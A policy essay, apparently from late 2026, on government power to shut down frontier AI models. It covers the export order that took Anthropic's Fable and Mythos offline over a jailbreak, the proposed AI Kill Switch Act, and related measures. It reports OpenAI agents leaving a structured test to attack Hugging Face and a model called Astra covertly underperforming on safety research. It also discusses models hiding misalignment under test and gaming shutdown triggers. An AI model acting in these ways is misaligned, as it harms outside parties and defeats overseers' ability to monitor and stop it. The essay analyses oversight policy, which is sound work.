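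A better argument for the order than the vulnerabilities themselves is that a trick for getting past Fable's safeguards on a harmless task might also work on a harmful one. Those safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release. Anthropic answers that it sets its filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon's trick unlocked only requests within that margin, a claim engineers can test. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with its contents. The published evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic, and officials may have had results they did not publish.

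Anthropic had also helped to create the alarm. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who said that if you call your product a munition in every press release, "eventually a government takes you at your word".

### An export rule used as an off switch

According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no reason. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, so the requirement covered foreign residents and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter did not order a shutdown, and under its terms Americans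 could have kept using both models.

Even so, a shutdown seems to have been the aim. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising the models would have to come offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026).

The government used a type of letter that lets it impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and in private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials had often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly. The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries, then applied it to every foreigner. Fable's users also receive only its answers, not the model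 itself, and regulators had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. A lawsuit filed on 23 June made a similar argument.

None of this delayed the shutdown. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it within five hours, because the penalties for disobeying were immediate and any court ruling would have come later.

### What customers lost

The order affected security teams most. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, and many companies with access were using it to find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers did, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). More than a hundred security and technology executives, including some from Google and Adobe, signed a letter saying the government had "taken the best models away from defenders".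 A spokesperson for Amazon's cloud business confirmed to the Miami Herald that it had lost the models too.

These complaints show that people were annoyed and some defensive work stopped, but they don't measure the harm. The available figures concern Anthropic's finances, and losing its best models for two and a half weeks evidently did not cripple the company. While the ban was in force, the forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that Anthropic would be worth about $627 billion 90 days later in a bad case. Once the government had lifted the ban, that estimate was about $720 billion. FutureSearch's central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's revenue rose 45 percent in the following quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers that growth slow for Anthropic but blames other things, such as unpopular models and competition from OpenAI.

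### How the models came back

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. By the following Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal, and Anthropic had no published test to pass. On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

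Officials at first reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build, but they later accepted less. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre rejected the first changes as inadequate and that Anthropic then made more. Anthropic says the final version blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

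Mythos returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore it to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Officials relied on knowing who these users were. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

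Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. With Amazon, Google and Microsoft, it began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first measure, though that score would carry less weight because Anthropic helped write the scale. Even so, a shared scale would have let the two sides discuss the jailbreak's severity on 12 June, which would have been more useful than arguing about whether Anthropic was taking the matter seriously.

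The new classifier targets one known technique, and Anthropic expects people to find others. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that good, the new classifier probably reduced the risk less than one would expect from two and a half weeks of negotiation.

### Why this was an easy model to stop

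The American government stopped a commercially valuable model worldwide within hours, on disputed evidence. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that companies will always keep a frontier model running because it makes money. It also weakens the argument that competition prevents shutdowns, because officials went ahead even though Anthropic told them that other companies' models could do the same things.

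The government could act quickly partly because it had so little to lose from the shutdown. An agency that ignores most of the losses from a shutdown will order one too readily, which is the opposite of a company's usual mistake. The feud with Anthropic may have made the government even readier to act. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The administration also held up OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for review, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic was not the whole explanation.

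Other conditions made this shutdown much easier than a later one would be. The public had used Fable for only three days, so hardly anyone depended on it. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. If the order had come a year later and also covered the older models, customers would have lost far more.

The danger was also relatively easy to stop and to demonstrate. Officials feared that people would misuse the model, so cutting off users' access removed the danger. A misaligned model might do its damage inside the developer's own network, where the order would have let American employees keep running it. The order also barred foreign staff, who, as Rozenshtein observes, could have included researchers needed to fix the fault. Fable didn't conceal the problem, so Amazon's researchers could repeat their prompts and show officials the results, whereas evidence of misalignment may disappear when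 the model recognises a test.

### Whether the government would do it again

Some of the reaction should make officials more reluctant to order models offline again, because it exposed them to criticism. The administration had a programme to promote exports of American AI, and Ball told Axios that abruptly cutting off foreign users from the best models made the programme's strategy look irrelevant (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). CEPA, a policy institute, wrote that the order had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground. A White House official said "we never wanted this to happen".

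The opposite prediction is that an order is now more likely because officials know that one works. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that developers now need the government's permission to release a frontier model. When Lutnick let Mythos return, he reserved the right to change the controls again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at [its] disposal" if they don't cooperate before a release. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that similar actions could follow, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

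Both predictions may be right, but about different models. The precedent matters most before a release or just after it, when few customers would complain. It may make formal orders rarer, because developers who expect one will give in sooner. OpenAI told the White House about Astra's delay in August without being forced to. The backlash is likely to matter more once people depend on a model, since even withdrawing a three-day-old product provoked executives, allies and members of both parties.

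The first case after June fits this. The government left GPT-5.6 Sol on the market after the attack on Hugging Face. That attack did real damage to an outside company, whereas Amazon had only a demonstration. Leaving Sol available may have been the right decision, given its small part in the attack and the safeguards on customers' copies. But a government that had become quick to withdraw models would probably have at least suspended Sol while it checked.

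## Laws and preparations meant to make a shutdown usable

The Commerce Department took Fable offline with an export rule because Congress had never passed a law for stopping a dangerous AI model. In July 2026, two members of the House of Representatives proposed such a law.

A shutdown can fail because there is no working switch, nobody has the authority to order its use, the people with authority don't know about the danger, or they know and don't want to act. A law can fairly easily provide the switch and the authority, but whether those people are informed and willing to act depends much more on preparations made before a crisis.

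### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers companies that let others use a large AI system, for example through an API, and that earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system counts as large if developing it took more than $100 million of computing power at ordinary cloud prices. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

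A covered company would have to be able to stop the model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version.

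The government could give an order only after a "covered incident", which means that the model has done one of the following:

- It sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million of economic damage.
- It hid an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
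- It pursued a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether such an incident had happened, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary could then order any action proportionate to the incident, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied with the order. The department would check that it had.

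A company that objected would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no time limit on the order and no test for restarting the model.

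Defying an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. These fines are small for the largest developers. Anthropic took in roughly $180 million a day in the quarter after the June order, so it might save money by paying the fine and keeping its best model running. But the Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order, and few companies would want to defy the government openly over a dangerous product.

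### Whether the bill reaches the Hugging Face attack

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face (Rozen, 2026, *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*). The sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026), presents the bill as a response to both that attack and the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, though the bill's text probably covers neither.

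All four kinds of incident count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, ExploitGym, when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents left the test environment, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the attack happened during "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define.

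The bill may also not cover the research prototype behind most of the attack, which was never on sale. The bill applies to companies that offer "such technology" to others and earn money from it. If that phrase means each model separately, the bill excludes both the prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, which went on sale in July 2026 and earned nothing the year before. The sponsors probably meant all of a company's large models together, but the wording is open to dispute.

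The text on Lieu's website has a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, so whoever wrote the testing exemption probably didn't have the attack in mind. The exemption sensibly lets developers provoke bad behaviour in a laboratory without risking a shutdown order. Congress could keep that freedom and still cover the attack by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

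Even without the exemption, the reporting deadline might have been too slow. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI's security tool caught agents scanning the company's network on 27 June, so a report would have been due by 12 July. The day before, the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

The bill would not have given officials grounds to withdraw Fable in the June case either, because Fable caused no damage, hid nothing and did what its users asked. Anthropic would presumably call that a strength of the bill.

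The bill could miss an attack on another company. It might still cover Astra's covert underperformance on safety research, which harmed no outsider, because some of the underperformance happened in ordinary work and a model that hides its actions from a monitor meets the third definition.

The bill is not yet law. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass shutdown powers in its lame-duck session, between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. If Congress doesn't, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

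### California, Britain and the European Union

California Governor Gavin Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety on 18 September. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) describes the order as reviving parts of a bill that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, including its kill switch. The order told state agencies to speed up two new laws on independent AI auditors. It also asked a panel of experts how the state could make sure that dangerous models could be shut down, but it did not create a kill switch or a power to use one.

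In November, the panel said that companies should develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state should be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, and would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, compared with 15 days under current state law. Under the 48-hour limit, OpenAI would have had to report by 29 June.

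The state legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with legislators on "real shutdown authority".

Feldgoise and colleagues list Senate bill 5417 in Washington among the proposals to require AI kill switches. They note that only some of the proposals would also let officials order that a switch be used. Without that power, a switch helps a developer that wants to shut its system down, but doesn't help a government make an unwilling developer do so.

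The British proposal would have provided the authority. Hale (2026) reported its rejection on 14 September in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The government objected that Britain can't stop models from running elsewhere. California can't either, but many of the leading developers have their headquarters there.

The European Union already has some of the powers that others are debating. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A market restriction could protect European users while the same model kept running in the United States. Testing is a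 weak point here too. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption keeps the law from covering incidents like OpenAI's.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Obstacle it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced, not passed | No capability, no authority and, through incident reports, some of the lack of information |
| Senate bill 5417 | Proposed | No capability |
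| California's September order | Issued | Lack of information, by speeding up the auditor laws |
| California's November recommendations | Awaiting legislation | No capability, no authority and lack of information |
| British proposal | Rejected | No authority |
| EU AI Act | Powers in force | No authority within the EU market, and lack of information |

None of these measures makes an official willing to act. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary "may" order a stop but is not required to. Officials, like companies, may be reluctant to stop a model, particularly once millions of voters use it. The bill also does little about competitors, which can keep selling because an order goes only to the company that had the incident.

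### Triggers and automatic stops

People can make some of the shutdown decision in advance by writing down what will trigger it. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that California's "emergency" calls for judgement rather than measurement. So does "serious and immediate danger", the phrase in the outline of another federal bill, the SAFE AI Act. Two officials could disagree about whether the same logs meet either standard. A trigger such as an agent using a password that nobody gave it would leave them much less room to disagree.

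A clear trigger for shutdown does not guarantee that people will act on it. Most airline crews ignore their precise rules for abandoning an unstable landing, but a couple of airlines reported almost full compliance, which suggests that such rules can work.

An automatic shutdown doesn't require persuading anyone. Feldgoise and colleagues cite refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions. Such systems can be very reliable. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, all three running reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shut down automatically. They still melted down, because nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor stops and the tsunami had cut power to the cooling systems. An AI agent could also remain dangerous after a shutdown if it had already stolen passwords or started a copy of itself elsewhere.

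Automatic stops can also change the behaviour they are meant to control. In January 2016 China began suspending share trading whenever a main index fell 5 percent, and closing the market for the day if it fell 7 percent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators dropped the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before the next halt. A capable model with information about its shutdown trigger might similarly learn to stay just below it.

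Automatic stops for AI agents make most sense when each one is small. Suppose a developer runs a million agent sessions a day and its monitor wrongly stops one in a thousand. The resulting 1,000 needless interruptions a day may be tolerable if a supervisor can clear each in a minute. If each false alarm withdrew the whole model instead, nobody could use the model. Commercial products already offer small stops. Scribner describes one from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a customer's entire account. It also blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says the stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it.

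### Rehearsals and fallbacks

The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to maintain a switch but not to practise using it, which is a serious omission. OpenAI took ten days in July to find the last known copy of its research prototype. A drill would probably have revealed beforehand that the company had no inventory of copies. Anthropic's shutdown in June was a real test, but only of withdrawing models that were three days old.

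Fallbacks also need rehearsal, because applications in Kim's study that had software for switching models switched no faster than those without it. If a developer moved its customers to an older model for an hour each month, the newer one would be unavailable for about 0.14 percent of the year, and the developer and its customers would learn which products break.

A shutdown drill tests whether staff can carry out an order they already expect, but not whether an executive would give that order with billions of dollars at stake. Developers could partly test this with exercises in which executives have to decide whether to shut a system down based on ambiguous evidence, without knowing whether the alarm is real.

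### Paying for needless stops

Governments often pay farmers for animals killed to contain a disease, partly so that farmers won't hide outbreaks. Paying AI companies for shutdowns could work the same way. In the earlier invented example, the company would shut down its system only if the risk of disaster were above 6.25 percent. If the government covered $45 billion of the company's $50 billion shutdown cost, that threshold would fall to 0.625 percent, the same as society's.

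If the government covered all of a company's losses from a shutdown, the company might shut a system down over a trivial suspicion and might build fewer fallbacks. A fund that paid only for false alarms would avoid rewarding a developer for selling a dangerous model, but somebody would have to judge which alarms were false, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

The AI Kill Switch Act includes no compensation, and there is no direct evidence about how compensation would affect AI companies. Congress compensated airlines after September 2001, but only after the FAA had closed the airspace, so the payment can't have influenced the decision to close it. Compensation also wouldn't bring back customers who had moved to a rival during the shutdown.

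### Agreeing to stop together

A joint stop would address that last problem. Developers could agree on its triggers before anyone knew whose model would set them off, and a company is more likely to accept a strict rule when it doesn't know whether the rule will first hurt it or a competitor. But the tools for checking such an agreement don't exist yet, as the employees acknowledged in their letter.

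In an agreement between countries, the terms matter as much as verification. An article summarised in Lawfare's *Latest in Cybersecurity & Tech* argues that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development if it would be permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual agreement. Such a threat might get China to negotiate, but it might also convince Chinese leaders that the real aim was to hold them back. It also wouldn't help either side verify that the other had stopped.

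### Who should hold the power

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complain that nobody knows who would order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act partly answers this by naming the Secretary of Homeland Security, though the Secretary may not be the right person.

The June order gives people good reason to fear political abuse. The administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months when it ordered the company's best models offline without giving a reason. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument about the order, that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent standard for using it.

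Supporters of the bill can reply that a power with written conditions, a report to Congress and court review is safer than the export power officials already have. That is true, but the bill would leave the export power in place, so an official who couldn't show that a covered incident had happened could use it again. The required consultation is also a weak check, because the president appoints all three officials and can dismiss them.

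A better arrangement would let the Secretary act at once but make the order lapse after, say, seven days unless a judge extended it. The company would then lose a week at most to a malicious order, and the government would have a week to gather evidence. A judge might still know too little about AI to decide well, which is a reason to have independent technical advisers ready before the first case.

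### A mistaken stop, or a stolen switch

Even an honest official could do great damage by withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies rely on. To limit this risk, the bill requires proportionate action and requires the department to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. These provisions help only if a milder measure works and officials know who depends on the model. A list of critical users, each with a tested fallback, would be more useful than a general instruction to be careful.

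CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger the infrastructure they are supposed to protect. The Clipper Chip, an American proposal from the 1990s, would have encrypted phone calls while the government kept keys to decode them. Critics feared that anyone who stole the keys could also listen to the calls.

The comparison fits some switches much better than others. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the government would send an order and the company would carry it out, so there would be no government key to steal. Developers can already withdraw their own models, and an attacker who got deep enough into their systems could presumably do so today. The worry is stronger for chips that need a valid operating licence to keep running. Scribner describes a 2024 proposal for such chips from the Center for a New American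 Security, a think tank. An attacker who disabled the licensing system might stop many data centres at once, including those running harmless software.

### False reassurance

The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its controllers. The scenario is a fair warning about relying on a single software switch, because a law requiring one wouldn't restore the controllers' access.

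Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglect how to carry out that decision. Today, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully and quickly cut the power to a system that had escaped its operator's control. If a private firm wouldn't act, the government would realistically have to go through the courts.

In their scenario, a mid-sized firm runs a licensed model. The firm would probably earn less than $500 million from the model, so the AI Kill Switch Act, though apparently broad, wouldn't cover it. The Act would cover the developer, but the developer couldn't control the firm's copy unless the department's rules made developers keep a switch in the copies they license.

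People may also take more risks because they trust the switch. Suppose it works half the time. It then halves the danger from any given model, but if a developer trusts it enough to release a model three times as dangerous, the risk is 50% higher than with the original model and no switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, who supports the bill, says that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and expects developers with good controls to release products faster and in riskier markets. That is reasonable if the controls work, which is a strong reason to test them before anyone relies on them.

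### What the public would accept

Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut down powerful AI systems. Support for pausing AI development was much lower, at half of American adults, in a September poll cited by Klaassen and Frazier. That poll, taken after the summer's incidents, also found that six in ten saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

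The two polls used different questions, so the gap between 86 and 50 percent is only a rough guide. But it makes sense that more people would want a switch than would want somebody to use it now. Requiring a switch would barely affect the average voter. A pause in development would affect them more, though people would keep the models they already use.

Neither result shows how many people would accept losing a model they rely on. A more useful poll would ask whether respondents would still support a shutdown given a specific loss, such as a month without AI tools at work, and a specific level of risk. Even those answers would be uncertain, because people may be more willing to support a shutdown in a survey than when their own work stops. The Italians who looked for VPNs in 2023 and the ChatGPT users who got GPT-4o back within a day suggest that opposition can appear quickly once a service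 is gone.
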